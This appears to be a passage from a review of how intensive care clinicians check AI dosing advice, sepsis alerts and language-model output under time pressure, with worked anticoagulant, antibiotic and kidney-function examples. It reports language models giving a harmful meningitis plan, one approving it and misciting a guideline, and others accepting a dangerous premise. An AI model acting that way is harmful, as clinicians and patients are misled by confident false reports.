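# How intensive care clinicians check AI treatment recommendations when time is short

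## AI treatment advice in intensive care and what checking it involves

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing, or may fail within hours. Machines take over part of the organs' work. A ventilator moves air into the lungs, a dialysis circuit cleans the blood, and pumps push drugs into a vein at rates that staff change through the day. Monitors continuously track heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen. Clinicians use these readings to decide, many times a day, whether to give more fluid, transfuse blood, change an antibiotic or increase the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). Software now offers advice on some of these decisions. Clinicians should check the advice against the patient before acting, but it is uncertain how often they do so when time is short.

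Physicians prescribe, nurses give the drugs and watch the response, and pharmacists review doses, but these roles overlap. For example, an insulin infusion needs frequent glucose readings and quick changes of rate, and *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* describes substantial nursing involvement in that work. The team reviews each patient's treatment together on a brief ward round. In *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, a survey covering 390 German units, the reported times work out at about 4.3 minutes per patient. Residents and nurses usually attended these rounds, but pharmacists were not regular members, even though hospitals often rely on a pharmacist to run or interpret dosing software.

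### Doses, alerts and free text

Treatment advice from software comes as a recommended dose, a risk alert that triggers a treatment protocol, or free text from a language model.

Dose recommendations have the longest record of published use. The main method, model-informed precision dosing, starts with a population model, a set of equations fitted to earlier patients. The model predicts how fast a person of a given age, weight and kidney function will clear the drug. After the laboratory measures the drug in the patient's blood, the software corrects the prediction using Bayes' rule, weighting the measurement by how widely patients and measurements usually vary. It then calculates a dose that should reach a target exposure. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies of such software in routine use, all from 2020 or later.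 Eleven concerned vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high levels. Most of the studies that measured target exposure reported that more patients reached it, but fewer studies examined what happened to patients afterwards.

Some ICU systems take patient values directly from the electronic record. *Cost-effectiveness of data driven personalised antibiotic dosing in critically ill patients* describes one, AutoKinetics, which showed doses for four antibiotics at the bedside during a trial. Physicians could accept or decline each recommended dose. Software also sets insulin rates. According to *Intravenous insulin protocol reduces time to target glucose*, a critical care society's guideline favours infusions guided by an explicit decision support tool. But *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, which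 pooled non-randomised studies, found no clear gain in time to recovery. It found fewer recorded episodes of low glucose, but every study was at serious or critical risk of bias.

A risk alert marks a patient as likely to have, or soon develop, a condition such as sepsis (life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection). The alert contains no dose, so clinicians take the treatment, typically antibiotics and fluid, from the hospital's protocol. The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which Johns Hopkins University developed and the company Bayesian Health sells, scans the records of inpatients both in and outside intensive care. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) dates the system's first deployment to 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2026, and in September Bayesian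 Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for it.

CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert. Because the patients were grouped by how their clinicians responded, part of the gap may reflect which patients were easier to recognise or treat. The clearance means the FDA judged the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower standard than proof that it saves lives.

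A language model will fluently answer almost any typed question about treatment, even when it lacks the facts of the case. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) write in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* that ICU clinicians already use these models informally, but they give no count. The nearest figure comes from a Mayo Clinic pilot on ordinary hospital wards. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that 18 of 20 survey respondents used such a model, with a median of two prompts per workday.

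Devanand and colleagues sort possible uses into three tiers, according to the harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and how much independent judgement the task needs. Drug dosing and adjusting blood-pressure support fall in the highest tier, which they would keep out of routine care "regardless of time pressure, workload, or apparent confidence in the output". The tiers reflect the consensus of six specialists, and the literature search ended in January 2025, so it missed the models now in use. A stronger model would not by itself move dosing to a lower tier, because the tiers depend on what a mistake would do to the patient. But Devanand and colleagues also cite a lack of validation, which new trials could change.

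Whether dosing software is labelled AI makes little difference to someone checking a dose on a screen, but it can affect which studies a review includes. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies up to June 2024 and found that only 25 had put a model into a clinical environment. None of those 25 recommended treatments, and none used a language model or reinforcement learning, the method behind several experimental systems for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. These findings seem to conflict with Alghamdi's 15 studies of dosing software in daily use, probably because Berkhout and colleagues included only work described as AI and designed for the ICU, while pharmacists tend to describe their dosing programs as pharmacokinetics.

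Later surveys are similarly cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of routine, regulated decision support in ICUs across 34 systematic reviews. But reviews lag behind practice, and the FDA cleared the sepsis monitor five months after their search. As of late 2026, dosing software and sepsis alerts are in clinical use, and language models are used informally without much oversight. Reinforcement learning is still at the research stage. In a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) report that its use for ventilator settings still rests largely on retrospective data.

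### The steps of verification

Verification means comparing a recommendation with the patient, the chart or another source before acting on it. It includes several separate checks, and a clinician can do one carefully but skip another.

The first check is whether the advice is for the right patient. Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues (2026) tested antibiotic dosing software in a Turkish children's ICU in *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing*. The program had no link to the electronic record, so someone had to enter each child's age, weight, height and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. If they copied the weight from another child's chart, the program would give a plausible dose for the wrong child. A direct link to the record removes the copying, but a physician can still have the wrong chart open.

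The inputs must also be correct and current. *From Intelligent Operating Room to Smart ICU* notes that in patients on continuous dialysis, both kidney function and clearance by the machine can change over short intervals. Once levels have settled, a drug's exposure over 24 hours equals the daily dose divided by clearance, the volume of blood freed of the drug each hour. If the software infers a clearance of 4 litres an hour from the morning's creatinine and proposes 2,000 mg of vancomycin a day, the expected exposure is 2,000 / 4 = 500 mg·h/L. If kidney function has since worsened and clearance is now 2 litres an hour, the same dose leads towards 1,000 mg·h/L, twice the intended exposure, even though the software calculated correctly from the data it had.

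Even a fresh measurement can be inaccurate. The Italian insulin survey warns that finger-prick and venous glucose readings become less reliable when the circulation is unstable, which is when staff most want to act on them. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually build these systems on retrospective data whose quality and availability differ from those of the live record. No single clinician can see this problem from the bedside.

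Even with good inputs, the advice may be wrong for the patient's other organs or treatments. A dosing program can calculate a vancomycin dose correctly without accounting for a second drug that also harms the kidneys. A sepsis alert may lead staff to give a standard volume of fluid to a dialysis patient who cannot clear it. Staff in the Turkish unit compared every software dose with the maximum in a drug database and with the hospital's own protocols. The program also graded how well its model matched each measured drug level. For the ten children on model-guided vancomycin, the match at the first measurement was good in seven, intermediate in one and poor in two. A poor grade is a clear reason to check the dose again.

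Checking a recommendation also involves comparing it with what is happening at the bedside. Pinsky and colleagues argue that current systems are immature in situational awareness, the grasp of what is going on around a patient and what will probably follow. A recorded blood pressure of 80 may mean shock or a kinked pressure line. New bleeding around a catheter may be obvious to the nurse an hour before anyone charts it. Software can help least with this check because the relevant facts are not yet in the record.

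When the checks disagree with the advice, someone has to decide which to follow. In Bayraktar and colleagues' study, the pharmacist brought the recommendation to the ward round and the physician had full authority over prescribing. Devanand and colleagues want a senior clinician to review any language-model output that informs a patient's management, and tell staff who lack that review to escalate before acting. Experts outside medicine also seem content with human control over prescribing. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists, and about 90% placed prescribing at a level where AI assists and a human is always necessary. One of them based this on legal liability and made no claim about accuracy, which suggests that better software would not remove the need for a human.

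### Automation bias and the weight of advice

Research on human error calls skipped checks automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition of it as the tendency to use automated cues in place of one's own vigilant search for information. This can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by giving fluid because an alert wrongly called for it. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when nobody considers sepsis in a patient the software has not flagged.

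Lyell and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine written cases, each containing one dangerous order. Without software alerts, the students missed the dangerous order in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous order and a false alert for a safe drug, students missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64%. They could open a drug reference with one click and had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The students did worse with faulty software than with none, so the alerts had replaced some of the checking they would otherwise have done.

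Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people made such errors, following wrong advice even after opening all the information that contradicted it. A log showing that a physician viewed the creatinine result before signing is therefore weak evidence that the physician compared it with the dose.

Experimenters who want a number for reliance often use the weight of advice. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final answer:

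weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician would set a vasopressor at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the software recommends 0.30, and the physician settles on 0.15. The weight given to the advice is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.25, which means the physician moved a quarter of the way toward it. A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the physician adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the physician's first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

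The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice deserved to be followed. A weight of 0.9 is excellent if the software is right, and a weight of 0.25 might come from a careful look at the chart or from a habit of moving partway toward any advice. To learn about verification, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the advice and see whether the weight falls when the advice is bad.

### Where the time pressure comes from

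Clinicians are under time pressure when they have less time than a decision would otherwise take. In intensive care this pressure has several sources, and which shortcuts are acceptable depends on the source.

One limit on the time for checking is the patient's condition. When blood pressure is collapsing, checking delays urgent treatment, and a clinician may reasonably act first. For sepsis, Bayesian Health (2026) says in its statement on the FDA clearance that survival falls by up to 7.6% for each hour treatment is delayed. The company has a commercial interest in this figure, which is an upper bound. Even so, when the harm from delay builds over hours, there is usually time for a two-minute check.

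Hospital protocols also set deadlines, often as a number of minutes from the recognition of sepsis to the first antibiotic. These deadlines apply to stable patients as well as to those in shock. An alert that arrives before anyone suspects sepsis should give staff more time to think, but if the protocol counts the time from the alert, the alert creates a deadline for a patient who may not look ill.

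Workload is the most constant source of time pressure. In *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, observers followed five ICU physicians through 456 hours of work and recorded 17,953 clinical decisions, or about one every 90 seconds. Nine in ten were small, so physicians face hard choices less often than this rate suggests, but the small decisions still interrupt the attention that hard ones need. Alarms add to the load, and a sepsis alert has to compete with all of it for attention. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* counted about 123 alarms per bed per day even in the surgical and medical ICUs it used for comparison. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of ICU alarms require any action.

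The evidence is mixed on how much workload weakens checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is ending. Yet Lyell and colleagues interrupted their students in some cases with a dose calculation they had to finish before continuing, and found no significant change in either kind of error. However, ICU physicians face far more disruption than one interruption per case, and the students were already accepting most of the false alerts without being interrupted.

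## Clinical standards for anticoagulants and antibiotics: kidney function, bleeding, allergy and resistance

Drug labels and treatment guidelines set out most of the facts that could make a recommended dose dangerous for a particular patient. Manufacturers, regulators and specialist panels wrote them for clinicians prescribing unaided, but the same facts determine whether a dose recommended by AI is safe. When a clinician has only two minutes, the order of the checks matters as much as which checks are on the list. One dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, can cause a fatal haemorrhage in someone who is already bleeding. Staff can usually correct a slightly wrong antibiotic dose when the next one is due, but a severe allergic reaction may begin within minutes of the first dose.

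### What to know before giving an anticoagulant

ICU patients form clots easily because they lie still, have catheters in their veins and often have inflammation. Most receive a small preventive dose of an anticoagulant, and a patient with a clot in the leg or lung needs a larger treatment dose. Unfractionated heparin is given as an infusion and wears off within hours. Enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin, is injected under the skin once or twice a day. Apixaban, a direct oral anticoagulant, is a tablet that many patients were taking at home before admission for an irregular heartbeat.

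The first check is for bleeding. Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), a US drug label, rules out treatment during active major bleeding, and FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban)* label rules it out during active pathological bleeding. FDA's *Heparin Sodium Injection, USP* makes one exception, for bleeding caused by disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clotting throughout the small vessels uses up the body's clotting factors. Sanofi-Aventis urges extreme caution after a haemorrhagic stroke, with an active ulcer, and shortly after surgery on the brain, spine or eye.

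Both heparin labels list an unexplained fall in blood pressure or in haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as a reason to look for hidden bleeding. In intensive care, blood pressure can fall for many reasons, including sepsis, so a patient bleeding into the abdomen may trigger a sepsis alert. Labels rarely state which checks can be set aside when treatment is urgent, but the Sanofi-Aventis label calls for every patient to be assessed for a bleeding disorder before the first dose "unless treatment is urgently needed".

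Withholding an anticoagulant also carries risk. The apixaban label has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots. Rejecting a recommendation to anticoagulate because the chart is unclear is therefore not automatically safe.

Anaesthetists often place a fine epidural catheter beside the spinal cord for pain relief after major surgery. Bleeding there can compress the cord and cause permanent paralysis. Sanofi-Aventis advises waiting at least 12 hours after a preventive dose of enoxaparin before placing or removing the catheter, and at least 24 hours after a treatment dose. For patients with severe kidney impairment, the company suggests doubling the wait before removal. The FDA label for apixaban sets a wait of 24 hours between the last dose and catheter removal, then 5 hours before the next dose. Apixaban must also be stopped 24 or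 48 hours before elective surgery, depending on how much bleeding the surgeon expects. A program that calculates doses from weight and creatinine does not account for the team's plan to remove an epidural catheter that afternoon.

Clinicians need a baseline count of platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, as well as a current one. Heparin can provoke an immune reaction called heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), in which the platelet count falls while the patient clots more, sometimes badly enough to lose a limb. According to the FDA label for heparin, the fall usually begins 5 to 10 days after a first exposure, but it can come within 24 hours in someone who had heparin in the previous three months. A drop of more than 50% from baseline suggests HIT. A rule based only on the current count would miss a fall from 400,000 to 180,000 per cubic millimetre, a drop of 55%, because 180,000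 is within the normal range and well above 100,000, the label's threshold for stopping heparin.

Drug labels differ on whether patients who have had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) can receive heparin or enoxaparin again. Sanofi-Aventis bars enoxaparin for 100 days after an episode and for as long as antibodies circulate, and afterwards allows it only when clinicians have considered the alternatives. The FDA's heparin label advises against further heparin, especially in the first three to six months after an episode. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for its heparin lists any history of HIT as a contraindication. Software could approve or reject heparin for the same patient depending on which rule its developers chose, so a clinician who finds HIT anywhere in the record should look up the date and the antibody result. Once HIT is a serious possibility, clinicians have to stop all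 heparin, including the small amounts used to flush catheters.

Checking an apixaban recommendation also means checking the patient's liver function and other drugs. The FDA does not recommend apixaban in severe liver impairment. Ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir slow its removal from the body, so under the label clinicians halve a dose of 5 or 10 mg and avoid the combination in patients already on 2.5 mg. The first two are antifungals, so following a recommendation to treat a fungal infection can make a previously correct apixaban dose too high. The antibiotic rifampicin speeds apixaban's removal and can leave the patient unprotected against clots. Aspirin, other anti-inflammatory painkillers and some antidepressants increase the bleeding risk without changing the apixaban level.

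### When aPTT and anti-Xa disagree

Staff adjust a heparin infusion according to blood test results. The FDA label rules out full-dose heparin where staff cannot repeat a suitable test at proper intervals. The activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT) measures how many seconds plasma takes to clot after the laboratory adds an activator. The newer anti-Xa test measures how strongly the plasma blocks factor Xa, one of the proteins that heparin acts on. The aPTT therefore reflects the patient's whole clotting system as well as the heparin, while anti-Xa reflects the drug more directly. Hospitals commonly aim for an anti-Xa level of 0.3 to 0.7 units per millilitre during treatment.

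If the aPTT is far too long but anti-Xa is 0.4, the heparin level is on target and something else is prolonging the aPTT, such as a failing liver, warfarin, clotting factors consumed in sepsis, or an antibody that interferes with the test. A protocol that follows aPTT would cut the infusion and might leave a lung clot undertreated. But the patient may also be prone to bleeding, so the anti-Xa result alone is not enough to set the dose. When the aPTT is short and anti-Xa is still 0.4, inflammation has often raised the level of clotting factors. Increasing the heparin to lengthen the aPTT could then give the patient too much. The FDA label describes this as heparin resistance and lists fever, infection, cancer and recent surgery among the conditions in which it occurs.

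A high anti-Xa with an unremarkable aPTT is often due to apixaban, which also blocks factor Xa. Its effect lasts at least 24 hours after the last tablet, so when a patient switches from apixaban to heparin, the test measures the effect of both drugs. Lowering the heparin rate based on that result may be wrong, and hospitals often rely on aPTT until the apixaban has cleared. High bilirubin, high blood fats or ruptured red cells can make some anti-Xa assays give falsely low results.

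When the tests disagree, the clinician holds off the automatic rate change and looks for the cause. The clinician examines the patient for bleeding, asks whether the nurse drew the sample from a line carrying heparin, and checks the aPTT from before treatment and any anticoagulant taken in the past few days. A repeat sample and a call to the laboratory or a haematologist usually show which test to follow. If the patient is bleeding or the clotting time is excessively long, the FDA label calls for stopping the heparin promptly, and the clinician can look for the cause afterwards.

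Sanofi-Aventis considers aPTT inadequate for monitoring enoxaparin, so a normal aPTT does not show that the previous night's injection has worn off.

### How a creatinine clearance estimate goes wrong

The kidneys remove enoxaparin, and its label sets the dose by creatinine clearance. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, and its clearance is a guide to how fast the kidneys remove drugs. Clinicians rarely measure clearance. They estimate it, most often with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

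clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the result is (140 − 70) × 80 / (72 × 1.0) = 5,600 / 72, or about 78 mL/min.

Suppose he then goes into shock and stops making urine. A few hours later his creatinine is 1.4. The formula gives 5,600 / 100.8, or about 56 mL/min, which looks like a moderate decline, but his true clearance may be close to zero. The formula assumes a steady state, in which the kidneys remove creatinine as fast as the muscles make it. When the kidneys stop, creatinine builds up in the body's water, and the blood level reflects how much has accumulated so far.

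By a rough calculation, the error lasts for hours. A clearance of 78 mL/min at a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL implies that his muscles make about 1,120 mg of creatinine a day. If his kidneys remove none of it and it spreads through about 48 litres of body water, the level rises by about 0.1 mg/dL an hour and reaches 1.4 after about four hours. The formula's estimate drops below 30 mL/min only when creatinine passes 2.6, roughly 16 hours after the kidneys failed. In practice the lag is often longer, because very ill patients make less creatinine, infused fluid dilutes it, and many units measure it only once a day.

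The cut-off on the enoxaparin label is 30. Above it, the usual treatment dose for a clot is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, which for this man is 80 mg twice a day, and below it the dose is 80 mg once a day. Software that applies the label correctly to an estimate of 56 will recommend 160 mg a day, twice the labelled dose for severe impairment. If he has his first injection at hour four, the second is due at hour 16, just as the estimate nears the cut-off. The wrong estimate would also halve the recommended wait before removing an epidural catheter after a treatment dose, from 48 hours to 24.

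Even the once-daily dose may be too much for someone with no kidney function. Sanofi-Aventis suggests monitoring anti-Xa levels in patients with kidney impairment, but many clinicians would switch to a heparin infusion. The liver and the immune system's scavenger cells break heparin down, and staff can stop the infusion quickly.

Apixaban poses a different problem. For atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat for which patients most often take it, the FDA label lowers the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day when at least two of three conditions hold: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man is 70 and weighs 80 kg, so he can meet only the creatinine condition, and a rise in creatinine alone will never lower his dose under this rule. Prescribing rules outside the United States also use creatinine clearance, and some advise against apixaban below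 15 mL/min, so two programs could give different advice for him even if each followed a valid label.

Urine output over the past few hours and the previous creatinine level reveal a kidney problem faster than any formula. A creatinine rise of 0.4 mg/dL within two days meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury. Staff can also measure creatinine clearance from a timed urine collection, by multiplying the urine creatinine concentration by the urine volume, then dividing by the blood creatinine concentration and the collection time. If the patient produces no urine during the collection, the calculated clearance is zero, whatever the blood creatinine level.

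### Choosing the antibiotic

Clinicians first choose which antibiotic to give, and that choice depends more on the patient's history than on the latest blood results. Kidney function then affects the dose.

Clinicians need to check what an allergy entry refers to, because "penicillin allergy" in a chart may mean a collapse that needed adrenaline, a blistering skin reaction, a childhood rash or an upset stomach. The first two rule out penicillin in an emergency, but the others may not. Most people with a penicillin allergy on their record tolerate the drug when specialists test them. Software that treats every entry as absolute may recommend a weaker or more toxic alternative for a septic patient. It may also recommend a drug that causes anaphylaxis if the patient's allergy is missing from its data. Asking the patient or a relative what happened takes under a minute, but it isn't possible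 when the patient is sedated and no relative is there.

The likely source of infection narrows the choice of antibiotic. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international guideline for adult sepsis, suggests adding an antibiotic that covers anaerobes, bacteria that grow without oxygen, when the infection comes from the abdomen, a brain abscess or dying soft tissue. Patients with sepsis from the lungs or urinary tract are unlikely to benefit, and observational studies link unnecessary anaerobic cover to more deaths. Some sources, such as pus trapped behind a blocked bile duct, need a surgeon as well as antibiotics, and the guideline suggests dealing with the source within about six hours.

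Earlier cultures show whether the patient carries bacteria that resist the usual drugs. The guideline's risk factors are colonisation or infection with the resistant organism (within the past year, according to its text), long courses of broad-spectrum antibiotics, and a long stay in a unit where resistance is common. Prescott and colleagues suggest a drug that covers the particular organism for patients at high risk, and suggest against it for those at low risk. The evidence is thin, but it is strongest for a previous culture of MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. Pooled studies linked such cover to lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.71), mainly because of observational studies of MRSA. Studies of resistant gram-negative bacteria showed no visible difference in deaths.

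The panel left the choice of specific drugs to other guidelines. Antibiotic resistance varies by location, so a recommendation that suits a patient in one hospital may fail for the same patient in another. Clinicians check the recommendation against the local antibiogram, a table of which drugs still work against which bacteria, or ask an infection specialist.

### Kidney function and the first dose

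The first antibiotic dose has to fill the body, and later doses replace what the body removes. As an approximation:

first dose = target concentration × volume of distribution

later dosing rate = target concentration × clearance

The volume of distribution is the volume of fluid through which the drug appears to spread. The first equation does not include clearance, so kidney function usually matters little until the second dose.

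In the same 80 kg man, vancomycin has a typical volume of distribution of 0.7 litres per kilogram, or 56 litres. A first dose of 2,000 mg produces a level of about 36 mg/L whether his kidneys work or not. A day later, about 6 mg/L remains if he clears 4 litres an hour, but about 29 mg/L remains if his clearance has fallen to 0.5 litres an hour. A second dose of 2,000 mg would then raise the level to about 42 mg/L in the first case and 65 mg/L in the second.

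Sepsis often lowers the drug concentration that a first dose reaches. Fluid leaks out of the blood vessels and resuscitation adds more, so the drug spreads through a larger volume. A program that reduces the first dose because creatinine is high may undertreat the patient in the hours when the infection is most dangerous. For beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillins, Prescott and colleagues call for a full loading dose followed by a slow infusion, which they strongly recommend over short infusions. In 18 trials with 9,108 patients, slow infusion prevented about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients.

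For later doses, the clearance estimate can be too high or too low. Some patients, often younger ones with trauma or early sepsis, clear drugs abnormally fast (augmented renal clearance). If a patient clears 8 litres of vancomycin an hour, 2,000 mg a day gives an exposure of 2,000 / 8 = 250 mg·h/L, half the 500 mg·h/L expected at a clearance of 4 litres an hour. The patient's creatinine is reassuringly low, so the screen shows no sign of a problem. Kidney injury present on arrival may also improve within a day or two, so a dose reduced on the first morning can be too small by the third.

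Clinicians need to check each drug separately when a patient is on dialysis. Dialysis removes some antibiotics so well that patients need an extra dose after a session, but the FDA finds that it has little effect on apixaban. Measuring drug levels in the blood avoids much of this guesswork. Prescott and colleagues suggest doing so in selected patients, but eight trials with 1,241 patients left it unclear whether these measurements save lives.

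Enoxaparin follows a similar pattern, though for a different reason. The treatment dose for a clot is 1 mg/kg with or without severe kidney impairment, but the impairment lengthens the wait before the next injection. A clinician unsure about the man's kidneys could give the first 80 mg, provided the bleeding checks were clear, and would then have up to 12 hours to check his kidney function. Kidney function can matter from the first dose, however. Severe impairment lowers the preventive dose of enoxaparin from 40 mg to 30 mg from the start, and some antibiotics can damage the kidneys further, so it helps to know about kidney injury before choosing them.

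### How long an antibiotic can wait

Prescott and colleagues base the deadline for antibiotics on how ill the patient is and how likely infection is. Anyone who may be in septic shock, in which infection has caused the circulation to fail, should have antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition. The same applies to patients without shock when sepsis is probable or definite. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow time for a rapid investigation, but antibiotics should be given within three hours of the first suspicion if concern for infection persists. When infection is unlikely, they suggest deferring antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

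The one-hour recommendations are strong, but the panel rated the certainty of the evidence for them as very low. The evidence came from a review of 42 observational studies with 190,896 patients, two later observational studies and two randomised trials. Earlier treatment was associated with fewer deaths overall, most consistently in septic shock, but the margins of error included the possibility of no difference. The observational studies are also hard to interpret because patients who get antibiotics late often have unusual symptoms or other illnesses, which can affect survival regardless of the delay.

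Neither trial found a clear benefit. In one, with 872 emergency patients, a one-hour protocol led to antibiotics being given 73 minutes sooner, and the estimated effect on deaths ranged from about half as many to 39% more. In the other, ambulance crews gave antibiotics 96 minutes sooner, and death rates hardly differed. But few of these patients were in shock, so the trials cannot show that delay is harmless for patients in shock. The panel chose to act on weak evidence because septic shock kills so many people.

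Bayesian Health's figure for the survival lost with each hour of delay is therefore a poor guide to an individual case. When a patient is in shock, clinicians have time before the deadline to ask about allergies and glance at old cultures, but not to do a long search. Three hours is enough to do every check properly for a stable patient who may not be infected. Between 10% and 30% of patients who start treatment for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection.

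Clinicians interpret the guideline differently. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, the intensive care physician Kathryn Pendleton says the 2026 edition backed off somewhat from the one-hour instruction, but Prescott and colleagues write that their timing recommendations have not changed since 2021. The three-hour allowance is therefore at least five years old, and a hospital alert that calls for antibiotics within an hour for every suspected case is stricter than the guideline.

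A check by a second person need not slow treatment either. The guideline cites a randomised trial in which an early-warning flag in the record also notified the emergency department's pharmacist. Patients in that group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

### Which checks come before the first dose

Clinicians can use the reasons given in the labels and the sepsis guideline to sort the checks by urgency, although the documents do not sort them this way. A check belongs before the first dose if missing it could cause harm that a later correction would not undo.

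| Treatment | Before the first dose | Before the next dose, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Any anticoagulant | Active or recent bleeding; platelet count; past HIT; other anticoagulants already in the body; spinal catheter or planned procedure | Signs of new bleeding; platelet trend, especially from day 5 |
| Heparin infusion | Baseline aPTT; a way to repeat the tests | aPTT or anti-Xa, and the reason for any disagreement |
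| Enoxaparin | Weight; urine output and creatinine trend, at least briefly | Dosing interval; anti-Xa level if the kidneys are failing |
| Apixaban | Severe liver disease; interacting drugs; kidney function | New antifungals or other interacting drugs; upcoming procedures |
| Antibiotic | Allergy and type of reaction; likely source; past resistant cultures; blood cultures, if staff can take them without delay | Exact kidney function; dialysis schedule; drug levels; culture results; whether to narrow or stop |

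The table lists more checks before the first dose for anticoagulants because a single dose can cause immediate harm, while the benefit usually builds over days, except in cases such as a large lung clot. For antibiotics, most checks can follow the first dose, and some must, because cultures take a day or more. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) says blood cultures should ideally be taken before the antibiotic is given, since a dose already in the blood can stop bacteria from growing in the laboratory. If the cultures identify the organism and the drugs that kill it, the society strongly recommends stopping any antibiotics the patient does not need.

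### Errors in AI advice on infection and anticoagulation

Dosing software and language models fail on different items in this list. A dosing program usually starts from a drug that someone has already chosen, so its errors are in the dose. The program that Bayraktar and colleagues tested also graded how well its model fitted each patient's drug levels, which gave staff some warning when the fit was poor. A language model can get the choice of drug, the timing or the whole plan wrong, and its text may not show any sign of the error.

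Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal brain infection, in a patient with HIV. The plan looked thorough, but it started HIV drugs early, which had increased deaths in a randomised trial, and relied mainly on medication to lower the pressure around the brain, although guidelines recommend draining fluid. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check the plan, it approved it. When they then asked when to start the HIV drugs and requested references, GPT-4 again recommended starting early and cited a World Health Organization guideline that recommends against doing so. It gave the correct answer only after the researchers named the trial. This example gives clinicians who are short of time a reason to be wary of using a second model to check the first.

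Schwartz and colleagues also collected results from other teams. Dash and colleagues had 12 physicians review answers to 66 clinical scenarios, and about a third of the answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. Howard and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 infection questions that contained a bad assumption, such as which tablets to prescribe for sending a patient home when that patient was about to need a ventilator. The model answered without challenging the request. Schwartz and colleagues also expected models to leave things out, such as asking about allergies, and noted that the models lacked information on local resistance.

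These models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the models clinicians use in late 2026. Some of the causes still apply, though, because no model, however capable, can take account of an allergy, a previous culture or a local resistance pattern that nobody has given it.

The review's most telling figures on anticoagulants concern the interpretations printed on electrocardiograms, a much older kind of automation. In one study, clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulation. Checking platelets, kidney function and spinal catheters would not have caught this error, because the dose may have been right for the patient's weight and creatinine even though the patient did not have atrial fibrillation.

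## Clinical standards for transfusion, fluids and vasopressors: when signs conflict

Decisions about blood, fluid and vasopressors depend on measurements that change within minutes and sometimes contradict each other, whereas most checks on an anticoagulant or an antibiotic concern facts that clinicians can look up, such as an allergy or the time of the last dose. A patient with a low haemoglobin (the protein in red cells that carries oxygen) may be bleeding, or the nurse may have drawn the sample near a running drip, which can dilute it. Low blood pressure may mean that the patient needs more fluid, that the heart cannot cope with the fluid already there, or that the pressure sensor has moved. Software that applies a threshold to one number will often be right for stable patients, but it is harder to recognise the patients for whom the number is wrong or the threshold does not apply.

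### Haemoglobin thresholds and their exceptions

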